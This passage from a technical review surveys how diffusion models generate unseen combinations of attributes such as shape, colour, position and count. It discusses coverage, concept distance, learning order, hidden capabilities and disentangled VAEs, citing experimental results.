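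| Shape / colour | 93.2 / 94.5 | 98.0 / 95.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Position / size | 99.8 / 46.3 | 100.0 / 96.0 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| Position / shape | 97.6 / 12.9 | 99.6 / 54.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Position / rotation | 64.9 / 5.6 | 95.3 / 73.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Colour / count | 79.9 / 38.2 | 96.1 / 37.7 | 99.9 / 97.4 |
| Shape / size | 34.4 / 26.2 | 82.5 / 50.5 | 93.7 / 72.3 |
| Shape / count | 13.3 / 69.6 | 13.7 / 83.7 | 10.0 / 46.4 |

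At 25% coverage, models can be almost perfect or almost useless at producing unseen combinations, depending on the attributes. They easily combine colour with position and shape, but can hardly combine an arrow's rotation with its position until coverage reaches 50%.

These results don't isolate the effect of coverage as cleanly as the comparison with a fixed number of images. Every seen combination had the same number of images, so models with higher coverage also had more images in total and trained for more steps. Shape and colour are the only attributes for which Sethi and colleagues showed that variety helps when the total number of images stays the same.

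Shape and size are hard to combine partly because a circle and a triangle with the same size number cover different areas, so a model can't apply what it learned about size 12 in one shape to another. At 75% coverage, two-thirds of the size errors were size-12 triangles drawn about 8% too large, just outside the roughly 5% that the scoring rule allows.

Shape with count is the only pair for which more coverage helped neither attribute, and it is a clear case of a model failing on combinations that the data determine. Training used four shapes and up to three objects, which gives 12 cells, and any nine cells that include all seven values connect those values. The data therefore determined the three cells left out at 75% coverage, but the models got the shape right in only 10.0% of images. In most images, the objects had merged into a blob that fails the shape test. Neighbouring squares in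 the training images are only 2.5 pixels apart, so a small spacing error can merge them. The models did keep the gap for the combinations they had trained on, so the failure is real, but it doesn't show that they confused squares with triangles, and it comes from only three cells.

Adding attributes did not make recombination harder when training covered most combinations. One model trained on 75% of the 3,200 combinations of size, position, shape and colour, and got every attribute right on every unseen combination tested.

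### When one value is out of range

A forecaster could estimate joint accuracy by multiplying the accuracies for each attribute. This works only if the attributes fail independently, and the collapse of size accuracy at out-of-range positions suggests they may not. Sethi and colleagues also tested a model with four attributes.

| Request to the four-attribute model | Size correct | Position correct | Shape correct | Colour correct |
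|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values in range | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 100.0% |

An object of unfamiliar size still had the right shape, colour and position. When the requested position was too far to the right, the object was in the wrong place and usually had the wrong shape. In 65% of these images, the model drew something malformed that matched none of the four shapes. Two models trained on size, position and shape showed the same pattern, and their shape accuracy fell to 20.4% and 59.9%. In a model that combined position with rotation, an out-of-range position lowered rotation accuracy from 100% to 54.4%, but colour accuracy did not fall in any of the tests.

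Sethi and colleagues suggest that a model may couple the requested values because it processes them together. Position determines which patches of the image must contain the object, so an unfamiliar position can plausibly disrupt the object's outline but not its colour. This gives forecasters a reason to check that every requested value is within the training range before treating the attributes as independent.

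### The same question for recognition networks

Uselis and colleagues had compared variety with repetition in classifiers a year earlier. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on pictures of single objects to predict two attributes, such as the colour and the digit. With three values per attribute and six of the nine pairs in training, the networks were nearly perfect on seen pairs. On unseen pairs, accuracy in each dataset fell by only 3% to 17% for one attribute but much further for others. The six training pairs connect all six values, so the networks again failed on reachable pairs.

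When the researchers quadrupled the training set, in some datasets to 120,000 images, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed 60–80% below accuracy on seen ones. But this experiment used only three of the nine pairs, and each colour appeared in only one shape. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a network can answer both questions by looking at colour alone, and no number of such images would reveal the mistake. The result therefore shows that more images of the same pairs can't replace missing pairs, but it doesn't show that dataset size never matters.

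Adding pairs did help, and so did giving each attribute more values. Uselis and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out why, and describe three phases:

- With up to about 10% of combinations in training, the features didn't reliably distinguish the values of each attribute, and accuracy on unseen pairs was no better than chance.
- Between 25% and 75%, the features contained enough information to identify every value, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 60–80%.
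- Above 75%, adding one vector per value reproduced more than 80% of the variation in the features, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

This qualifies the theorem that two combinations per value are enough, since these networks needed about three-quarters of the grid before their features became additive. The figures also make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers deliberately gave them every chance by choosing the point in each training run with the highest accuracy on the test pairs.

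### Two objects in one picture

All the single-object results suggest measuring coverage. But Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* that coverage was a poor predictor for pictures with two objects. Their diffusion models drew one icon above another from a caption that named both and stated which was on top. The researchers trained on sets of 30 to 90 icons and proposed two other measures. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in each position. Balance is how evenly each icon's appearances divide between top and bottom.

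Models trained on incomplete sets never reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, and with few icons they stayed below 50%. Models trained on complete and balanced sets reached 100% for every number of icons, although the researchers had deliberately given these sets low coverage. Some of the models that failed had trained on sets with much higher coverage.

The conflict with Sethi and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Suppose we draw a grid with the top icon in the rows and the bottom icon in the columns, so that "cat on top" is one value. In an incomplete set, an entire row or column may be empty. If a model has never seen a cat on top, its training data lacks a value, not just a combination. Sethi and colleagues' grids had no missing values. Coverage is informative when every value appears in the training data, but it can mislead when some are missing.

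With few icons, models also did worse when the training set included every value but some appeared more often than others, so a forecaster should check how often each value appears as well as whether it appears at all.

Chang and colleagues repeated the test with a small set of photographs of two household objects side by side. The training sets all covered between 44% and 50% of the possible scenes. Accuracy was 48.6% with the complete and balanced set and between 10.2% and 28.5% with the others. The models' usual mistake was to draw the right two objects in swapped places. Their first experiments with icons had failed because the image network lacked positional encodings, the signals that mark where each part of the picture is. An evaluator who knew only the training data would have missed this cause. The models could generalize once the researchers added the encodings.

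### MOSAIC

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* introduces MOSAIC, a program that renders three-dimensional scenes with several objects. Its main experiments use three grids, each with ten values per attribute:

- **Attribution:** the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube beside it.
- **Counting:** the colour of the spheres in a scene and their number, from one to ten.
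- **Spatial relations:** the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere, in ten steps around the circle.

The researchers removed whole diagonals from each grid. A diagonal has ten cells, one in every row and column, so removing it takes exactly one partner away from every value. They removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals, which left between 20 and 100 pairs for training, and added images of the remaining pairs to keep the total at about 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. The networks had about 90 million parameters, four times as many as those in the Visual Generative Lab.

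On seen pairs, the models did well in attribution and spatial relations at every dataset size. They did worse in counting, but improved with more images. On unseen pairs, accuracy declined in all three tasks as more diagonals were missing. Larger datasets raised accuracy but did not stop the decline, which was smallest in attribution and steepest in spatial relations.

With half the pairs missing, the kinds of mistakes also differed. Wrong colours tended to resemble the right ones, such as red or blue instead of purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. Wrong directions fell around the circle with no clear pattern. Near misses suggest that a model has learned a value but renders it imprecisely in a new combination, while the scattered directions suggest that the model had not learned direction separately from colour.

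Missing information can't explain these failures. Even with eight diagonals removed, the remaining two lie next to each other, and their 20 pairs form a single ring through all 20 values, as in the proof by Uselis and colleagues. A path of seen pairs therefore connected the two values in every unseen pair in MOSAIC, though for some the shortest path was nine pairs long. The study doesn't report whether success was more common for pairs with shorter paths.

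The researchers tried training for longer, but this made no difference because accuracy had levelled off. A U-Net, an older type of network, failed in the same way. Replacing the simple codes for each value with a text encoder's output raised accuracy on unseen pairs, but accuracy still fell as more diagonals were missing. Restricting objects to fixed sectors of the image improved counts and directions but worsened colours, so joint accuracy hardly changed.

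Another test paired more realistic objects, such as dogs, beds and laptops. The models did well on pairs they had seen, but their performance dropped rapidly on unseen ones. They often drew only one object or got the second one wrong.

The grid's layout makes this last result harder to interpret. The first diagonal removed contains every pair of identical objects, such as two laptops. A model trained without it never sees two of the same object and may learn that the objects in a picture always differ. It might then draw one laptop when asked for two. The grid also lists each mixed pair twice, once in each order. With up to five diagonals removed, every mixed pair missing in one order remains in the other, so a couch and a bicycle may still appear together in training. Unless label order affects the image, the only new scenes at that level are those with two identical objects. Attribution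 has a milder form of the first problem, since its first diagonal contains every pair with a sphere and a cube of the same colour.

### Combinations in video

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with moving objects. Diffusion models received the first frame of a simulated scene and generated what happened next as objects fell and collided. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, such as jars, bars and sticks, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers held out ten combinations and trained models on 6, 30 or all 60 of the rest. People judged 67% of the generated videos of held-out combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

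Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew tenfold along with the coverage. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to scaling the data, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Variety is the more likely cause, given the results of the experiments that used a fixed number of images.

The six combinations in the smallest set included every pair of object types, but this was not enough for new groups of four. If we treat each object type as an attribute that is either present or absent, weighted sums need at least eight combinations to determine all 70, so six were too few even in theory. The theory fits poorly here anyway, because a collision depends on both objects together and can't be split into separate contributions.

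Kang and colleagues also tested a smaller case that the theory does cover. After training on videos of red balls and blue squares, a model given opening frames with a red square could turn it into a ball. The two training pairs share no value, so nothing in the data determines how a red square should behave. The model relied on colour, which in comparisons of this kind had the most influence on which training examples the models imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape. This order could help a forecaster guess both that an unreachable combination will fail and what will appear in its place.

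Later video studies address somewhat different questions and do not separate the effects of coverage and quantity as the image studies do. *MPMWorlds* (2026) has the most similar design, with one test set of entirely new physical scenes and another of familiar scenes with changed layouts or materials. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a model trained on synthetic clips with one object each could also analyse real videos with several. However, that model started from a large text-to-video system that had probably already been trained on many scenes with several objects. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models reproduce regularities such as falling and colliding without enforcing physical laws.

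### Does the number of objects explain the disagreement?

MOSAIC's scenes contain several objects and most of the Visual Generative Lab's contain one, so the number of objects could explain why their conclusions differ. Some evidence supports this. In the Visual Generative Lab, the two attribute pairs that involved several objects were among the hardest. Colour with count needed 75% coverage, and shape with count never succeeded. The most telling evidence is that a single object's colour and position recombined almost perfectly at 25% coverage, while colour and direction from a second object formed the hardest of MOSAIC's three grids.

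In other results, difficulty did not rise with the number of objects. In MOSAIC, spatial relations were harder than counting, although the spatial scenes had two objects and the counting scenes had up to ten. Chang and colleagues' models drew two icons in new pairings without error. Single objects can also be difficult, as the 5.6% accuracy for rotation shows.

A better explanation may be whether one value can be drawn without regard to the rest of the picture. A direction exists only between two objects, a row of shapes must be spaced correctly, and the same size number means something different for each shape. The additive theory would predict difficulty in all of these cases. But this explanation also has exceptions. Shape and position seem as independent as two attributes can be, yet shape accuracy on their unseen combinations was only 12.9% at 25% coverage.

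The studies also appear to disagree about whether more images of the same pairs help. They made no consistent difference in the Visual Generative Lab but raised accuracy on unseen pairs in MOSAIC. Both studies used roughly 200 to 2,000 images per pair when MOSAIC's models trained on half the grid. However, MOSAIC's scenes vary more, and some of its models had not yet mastered even the values they had seen. In a simpler test without colour, a model trained on 10,000 images drew single spheres correctly every time but groups of ten only 44% of the time. Extra images help while a model is still learning to draw what is in the training set, but after that new combinations matter more.

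"Fundamental limitation" is therefore too strong a description of MOSAIC's results, because accuracy on unseen pairs rose with both coverage and dataset size, and the networks were tiny by commercial standards. Sethi and colleagues' more optimistic finding is also limited, since it comes mostly from single flat shapes and coverage of at least 25%, which is far denser than any web collection. Neither study trained the same network on the same pairs of values with one object in the scene and then with two, a comparison that would show how much the second object lowers accuracy.

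## In what order do new combinations appear during training, and how suddenly?

The accuracies in the previous section describe models at the end of training. Partway through, a model may fail on a combination that it will draw correctly a few thousand steps later. A forecaster therefore needs to know when a new combination is likely to appear and whether earlier results give any warning of it.

### Concept distance

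Okawa and colleagues tracked this order with a concept graph. Each combination is a point, and a line joins any two combinations that differ in exactly one attribute. Concept distance, the number of attributes in which two combinations differ, is then the length of the shortest path between them:

d(C, C′) = Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≠ c′ᵢ]

Each term is 1 if the two values of attribute i differ and 0 if they match. If there are three attributes with two values each, the graph is a cube.

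Their main experiment varied shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). Each combination is written as three digits, one per attribute in that order. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 small images of four combinations and generated 50 images of each of the eight possible combinations after every epoch (one pass through the training set).

| Combinations | Codes | Distance from nearest seen combination | Correct from about |
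|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, large red triangle, large blue circle, small red circle | 000, 100, 010, 001 | 0 | before the others |
| Large blue triangle, small blue circle, small red triangle | 110, 011, 101 | 1 | epoch 20 |
| Small blue triangle | 111 | 2 | epoch 40 |

All four unseen combinations eventually reached 100% accuracy. With background colour added as a fourth attribute, the combinations again appeared in order of distance, with those at distance 3 last.

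This order also fits the idea that reachable combinations are harder when they need larger weights, since only the small blue triangle needs a weight as large as −2. Distance and weights increase together here, so the experiment can't show which matters.

The pattern held only partly on the CelebA photographs. Okawa and colleagues used 15,000 training images, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. Accuracy mostly rose at distance 1 before distance 2, but the model learned one unseen combination before it had learned the training combinations. They attribute this to the larger number of women in the data. Not every combination reached full accuracy, which they attribute to limited training time. The classifiers would also have lowered the scores, because they identified gender correctly 96% of the time, expression 86% and hair colour 95%. If their errors were independent,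 even perfect pictures would have had a joint accuracy of about 78%.

### Why joint accuracy stays low and then rises

The model's images of the small blue triangle had roughly the right shape and size by epoch 4, but they were still red. The product of the three attributes' accuracies stays near zero while any one of them is near zero, so it rises late. Okawa and colleagues call this late rise multiplicative emergence.

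They illustrate it with a simple model of learning. Suppose a combination requires n separate abilities, and the network has a probability p of acquiring each missing ability at each step. It never loses an ability once it has it. The probability of still lacking a particular ability after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the probability of having it is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the network acquires the abilities independently, the probability of having all n is

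P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, this gives:

| | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Probability after 60 steps | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Steps needed to reach 0.9 | 45 | 66 | 76 |

P(n) reaches a chosen threshold P* at step t* = ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Because t* grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities n, each doubling of n adds about 13 steps here.

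In the formula, a larger n mainly makes the curves later, although Okawa and colleagues describe them as sharper. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 43 steps for one ability, 53 for three and 56 for five. The flat stretch before the climb grows more in proportion, from about 2 steps to 12 and then 19. The jump in the actual experiment has a simpler cause, which is that the small blue triangle's shape and size were already correct by the time it turned blue, so joint accuracy equalled colour accuracy. An average of the three accuracies would have looked much less dramatic, starting at about two-thirds and rising by a third.

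P(n) is also a probability over many training runs, and a single run either has the abilities or lacks them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same distinction in language models learning a grammatical rule. Average accuracy on new kinds of sentence jumped as the researchers changed the mix of training examples, but at the jump some runs scored 0% and others 80–100%. An average curve, whether smooth or sudden, may therefore not match any individual model. Image models also vary between runs. In the 25% coverage experiment on colour and count by Sethi and colleagues, mean count accuracy across six runs was 38.2%, with a standard deviation of 42.2 percentage points.

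### What component accuracies can forecast

Suppose a model draws the requested shape 95% of the time, the colour 90% and the size 80%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint accuracy of 68%, if errors are independent. Without that assumption, joint accuracy must lie between 65% and 80%. It is 80% if every image with the wrong shape or colour also has the wrong size, and 65% if no image has more than one error. The range is much wider when accuracies are low. Three attributes at 60% each give a product of 22%, but joint accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

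The attribute the model learns most slowly is the most useful one to watch. In the simple model, if all three abilities have p = 0.05, the probability of having all three after 60 steps is 0.87. If one of them has p = 0.01 instead, that probability falls to 0.41. If a checkpoint gets shape and size right but not colour, an evaluator can predict that joint accuracy will follow colour accuracy from then on.

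However, the accuracies have to be measured on the combination being forecast. The simple model treats "make it blue" as one ability that works on every object once the network has it. In Okawa and colleagues' own experiment, the network could draw large triangles and small circles in blue around epoch 20 but needed until about epoch 40 to draw a small triangle in blue. An evaluator who had measured colour accuracy on the other blue objects at epoch 30 would have forecast success too early. Independence can also fail within a single image, as when an out-of-range position caused errors in size and shape in Sethi and colleagues' models.

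### What makes an attribute slow

Okawa and colleagues suggest that the model learned colour last because most of the training objects were red. But if the four training combinations had equal shares, rarity alone can't explain the delay, because triangles and small objects were just as rare as blue ones and the model learned them much sooner.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, offer a better explanation, which they call concept signal. It measures how much the image changes when the value of an attribute changes:

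σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Here G is the process that turns a list of attribute values z into an image. Bright red and bright blue give a strong colour signal, while two similar shades of purple give a weak one.

To test it, Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. They varied the contrast between the two colours and the difference between the two sizes. Greater contrast made the model learn colour in fewer steps, and a greater difference in size did the same for size. Requests for a small blue circle at first produced small red circles when the size difference was large, and large blue ones when the colour contrast was strong. Park and colleagues call this stage concept memorization.

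The result is useful for forecasting because an evaluator can measure pixel differences before training begins. It also explains why attributes have no fixed ranking. Colour came last in Okawa and colleagues' images but had the most influence on Kang and colleagues' video models.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, worked out the mathematics in a simplified task. They replaced each combination with a cluster of points and trained a network to return whatever point it received. With two attributes, the training clusters lie at (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂), and the unseen combination is (μ₁, μ₂). The distance μ plays the role of the signal. If the network has a single linear layer and starts with small weights, its output for attribute k at time t is approximately

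μₖ(1 − e^(−aₖt)), with aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

where s is the number of attributes and σₖ is now the spread of the training points along attribute k. With distances of 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05, the rates are about 0.5 and 2, so doubling the signal makes learning four times as fast. More varied examples of an attribute also speed it up. Each attribute follows its own curve regardless of the others, just as each ability does in Okawa and colleagues' simple model.

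### Progress that reverses

Networks with more than one layer don't keep the attributes separate. In the deeper networks that Yang and colleagues studied, the output for the unseen combination first moved towards the correct point, then turned towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and finally came back to the correct point. Yang and colleagues call this swing-by dynamics.

In a two-layer network with two attributes, the error on an unseen combination can fall, rise and fall again during training. Each attribute has its own weight, which carries its value from input to output, and a cross weight connects the two attributes. All these weights start close to zero and grow early in training. If the cross weight happens to be positive, the strong attribute's value moves the weak attribute's output in the right direction, so the error falls before the network has learned to produce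 the weak attribute from its own value. Once the strong attribute's own weight is large, training pushes the cross weight back to zero. The weak attribute's output then drops and the error rises. The error falls again only when the weak attribute's own weight has grown.

Yang and colleagues saw the same reversal in a diffusion model trained on circles of two sizes and two colours. Its error on small blue circles fell, rose, then fell again. In the simplified task, the effect was strongest with few dimensions and mild with 64, so it may be hard to notice in a large model. If the cross weights suppress the weak attribute too strongly before it starts to grow, the network may never learn it. An evaluator who extrapolates from an early improvement, or gives up during the reversal, can therefore be wrong about both when the model learns a combination and whether it does.

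In sufficiently simple networks, theory can predict the timing precisely. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained linear networks on facts about made-up objects and relations. Each relation corresponds to a step of fixed length and direction, and the network had to infer, for example, that relation z is the same as x followed by y. Each network learned 16 such laws from differing amounts of evidence. In the single-layer networks, the median time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 epochs. Rydel predicted the times using only the training facts and the initial weights. At every depth tested, at least 98.8% of the predictions were within 25 epochs of the true time. No comparable calculation exists for the diffusion models above, whose layers are not linear.

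### How many examples the order depends on

Okawa and colleagues also varied how often the model saw a value by changing the number of images in one training combination from 0 to 300 and keeping the others fixed. About 10 images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours. The threshold was higher for learning to change shapes from images of large red triangles. In both cases, the model needed more of these images to produce unseen combinations than seen ones.

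Colour thus needed the fewest images, although it took the most training steps in the main experiment, so an evaluator can't infer either number from the other. The ranking by images needed is uncertain, because Okawa and colleagues' online summary lists size, not shape, as the attribute that needed more images. Each of these training combinations was the only one to contain its attribute value, so the threshold applies to learning the value as well as to recombining it. A later section covers whether developers could use such thresholds when filtering training data.

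Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, derived the number of examples for a different kind of combination, in which parts form larger parts. Their data come from an artificial grammar with L levels. Each symbol at one level expands into s symbols at the level below, and it can do so in m equally likely ways. The bottom level is the visible sequence, with a length of d = s^L. To produce sequences that obey the rules up to level ℓ, a diffusion model needs a number of training examples proportional to

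m^(ℓ+1)

Each further level therefore multiplies the requirement by m. This is because the model can treat two groups of symbols as interchangeable once it detects that they occur in similar surroundings, and the statistical evidence for this gets weaker at higher levels.

The number of training examples needed to learn all L levels is m^(L+1), which is polynomial in the length of the sequence. For s = 2, L = 3 and m = 8, the three levels need examples in the ratio 64 to 512 to 4,096, while the grammar can produce more than two million different sequences from each starting symbol. A model can therefore learn the rules from a tiny share of the possible combinations, but with too few examples it assembles correct small parts into an incorrect whole.

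Favero and colleagues found a similar order in a model trained on ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels. Textures came first, then patches of colour, then object-like parts and finally coherent scenes. This suggests that a combination that depends on distant parts of the picture should appear later than a local one at the same concept distance. Favero and colleagues did not test particular pairings, but the prediction is consistent with *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, which found spatial relations difficult.

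### A reachable combination that the model got wrong

In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained the model on a different set of four corners of the cube: 000 (large red circle), 100 (large red triangle), 001 (small red circle) and 111 (small blue triangle). Every attribute value still appeared in training, and every unseen combination differed from a seen one in only one attribute. But when the researchers asked for a large blue circle (010) or a small blue circle (011), the model drew small triangles.

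The training data determine both of these combinations. For the large blue circle, the weights are 2, −1, −1 and 1:

2 × (0, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 0)

The weights add to one, so 010 is in the discrete affine hull. The combination 011 is also in the hull, with weights of 1, −1, 0 and 1. Being in the hull therefore did not guarantee that the model would learn a combination. The size of the weights doesn't explain the failure either, because the model learned the small blue triangle in the main experiment, which had equally large weights.

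A likelier cause is that blue appeared only on small triangles. In the main experiment, the large red circle and the large blue circle differed only in colour, so the model could learn from them what the colour digit does. The new training set had no such pair, so "blue" could equally mean "small blue triangle". The other combinations rule out this reading for an additive model, but an ordinary network can still learn the shortcut, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments.

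Even this explanation is incomplete. Okawa and colleagues repeated the tests with mirrored versions of the two training sets, swapping the values of one attribute. Mirroring doesn't change the concept distances or which combinations lie inside the hull. Yet the model succeeded with one mirrored version of the failing set and failed with one mirrored version of the successful set, again producing triangles instead of circles. The particular values evidently matter as well as their arrangement, though differences between runs might also have played a part.

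The researchers then tried to repair the failing model by adding 101, 010 or 011 to its training data and training it further. It still drew small triangles when asked for blue circles. When they added one of the missing blue circles, the new examples overwrote much of what the model had already learned.

In Rydel's linear networks, by contrast, adding one fact late in training had a large effect when the existing facts left a law undetermined. Accuracy on unseen cases rose to between 77% and 100% within 2,000 epochs, compared with 3% to 11% without the extra fact. Those networks had lacked only information, whereas Okawa and colleagues' model already had enough but had learned the wrong rule from it, and one more combination did not change that rule.

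### Hidden capabilities

A model may also be able to draw a combination before it does so on request. Park and colleagues saved copies of their models during training and tried three ways of getting them to draw small blue circles. They made an ordinary request, and they added or subtracted the part of the model's internal representation that stands for a value such as blue. They also asked for a more extreme colour than the one they wanted, which they call overprompting, for example by replacing the red, green and blue levels (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) with (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

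Both interventions worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. Ordinary requests worked from about 8,000 steps, and only in some of the runs. Park and colleagues conclude that the model has a hidden capability in the meantime, meaning that it can draw the combination but the request doesn't yet activate the right internal code. As evidence, they took the part of a finished model that processes requests and put it into earlier copies. These copies drew small blue circles from about the same step as the interventions began to work.

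The interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, so their later success depended on something the model had learned by then, even if a request for extra blue may also compensate for a model that makes everything too red. The evidence is convincing for these circles, and it means that a claim about what a model "can produce" has to specify how the evaluator may ask for it.

Incomplete captions widen the gap between overprompting and ordinary requests. Park and colleagues trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles but left the word "red" out of some of the triangle captions. As they removed the word more often, requests for blue triangles produced purple triangles and finally red ones. With the word missing from half the captions, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. They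 compare these failures to a commercial-quality image model drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

A model trained on CelebA without pictures of women in hats did not produce them on request within two million training steps, but intervening on its internal code did produce them. A successful intervention therefore does not reliably predict when an ordinary request will start to work, or whether it ever will.

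Interventions also fail for some combinations. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports a fundamental difficulty in combining the outputs of ordinary conditional diffusion models at generation time to produce targets outside their training distributions. It recommends changing the architecture or the training instead. These findings may differ from those of Park and colleagues because of the kind of target as much as the kind of intervention, so neither result shows how often hidden capabilities occur.

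### Hidden or missing in a larger model

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public text-to-image model, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates groups of images, an object detector scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the original model already produces a correct image occasionally, reinforcement learning may only make such images more frequent.

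To find out, they generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts with both versions. They counted how often a single image was correct and how often at least one of the 32 was. If a model has a 5% chance of getting each image right for a prompt, it would produce at least one correct image in about 81% of batches of 32, so repeated sampling can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss.

| Skill | One image: before | One image: after | Any of 32: before | Any of 32: after |
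|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% |

For the first four skills, the original model could already draw nearly everything, and the extra training made it reliable. But for spatial relations, the original model failed 31 of the 100 prompts in all 32 attempts, while the trained version solved these 31 in 93% of attempts. With 128 attempts per prompt, the original model still solved only 89% of the relation prompts.

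The original model lacked the ability to arrange objects. In images for the 31 prompts where it drew both objects, it placed them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. This looks more like a new ability than a hidden one, though Zhang and Liu did not try interventions like those of Park and colleagues. The prompts are also ordinary, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, and the study doesn't establish which pairings were absent from the original model's training data. It tests the idea of hidden capabilities at a realistic scale but does not directly test the order in which unseen combinations appear.

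In a smaller experiment in the same study, Zhang and Liu ran the reinforcement learning themselves on relation prompts that used 60 kinds of object, leaving out 20 others. After 26,000 generated images, success had risen slightly for all objects, by about as much as one extra attempt per prompt would give. The model did not begin to solve prompts that the original had never solved until later. After 78,000 images, it solved these in 45% of attempts if both objects had been in the new training, but in only 11% if one had been left out and 14% if both had.

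New pairings of objects the model had practised thus came first, much as nearby combinations did in Okawa and colleagues' cube. But leaving out a second object made no further difference, which a count of unfamiliar parts would not predict. Training on another 17,000 images brought no improvement in any group. Because there was only one training run, it is unclear whether the left-out objects would eventually have caught up. The publicly released model, which had trained on all the objects and for much longer, solved most of these prompts.

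## Does a disentangled representation let a model recombine attributes?

Several models in the last section tied one attribute to another, such as blue to small triangles. An obvious remedy is to keep the attributes separate inside the model. In a disentangled representation, one part of the internal code stores only shape, another only colour, and so on. If a red circle has the code (circle, red) and a blue square has the code (square, blue), then a blue circle has the code (circle, blue). This code only recombines familiar parts, so a model that can draw each part should be able to draw a blue circle. If this is right, an evaluator could predict recombination by measuring how cleanly the code separates the attributes.

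Since at least 2018, researchers have tested whether disentanglement helps a model recombine attributes, and they still disagree. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) lists some studies that found no necessary link between the two and others that found a benefit in specific settings.

### Variational autoencoders and disentanglement scores

Most of the tests use variational autoencoders (VAEs), which consist of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, often ten numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximizes

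E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for the image, p(z) is a fixed distribution in which all the numbers are independent, and KL measures how far apart the two are. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and larger, such as 8, in a β-VAE. The larger value limits how much information the code can carry and pushes its numbers towards independence. The numbers then tend to correspond to separate attributes, but the reconstructions get worse. Two variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, apply the extra penalty only to the statistical dependence between the numbers.

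Scoring disentanglement requires a dataset with known attributes. In dSprites, white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background vary in size, rotation and position. 3D Shapes contains images of an object in a coloured room. The DCI score is computed by fitting a model that predicts each attribute from the code, then checking whether each number in the code matters for only one attribute. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the information that the two most informative numbers in the code each give about an attribute. Both scores are close to 1 for a cleanly separated code.

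Researchers test these VAEs by giving them an image of an unseen combination and checking whether they can reproduce it, because the models can't be told which combination to generate. This test is easier than generation in one way, because the input contains the right answer, but harder in another, because the encoder must first recognise the combination.

### From one missing cell to a missing block

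An early result was encouraging. In *Structured Disentangled Representations*, Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE on handwritten digits, removed images with certain combinations of attributes, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and retrained it. The retrained model could reconstruct the removed images. But they did not test a model with an entangled code, which might have done just as well.

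Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made that comparison with gaps of increasing size. On dSprites they used three:

- **A single cell.** They divided each attribute's values into three groups, which gives 243 cells, and removed one, containing ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom right corner.
- **A block.** They removed all squares in the right half of the image, a sixth of all combinations. Ellipses and hearts still appeared there.
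- **Extrapolation.** They removed everything in the right half.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with a wide range of disentanglement scores. All of them could reconstruct the single missing cell, but none could reconstruct the missing block or extrapolate. The score affected only how the models failed. When shown a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

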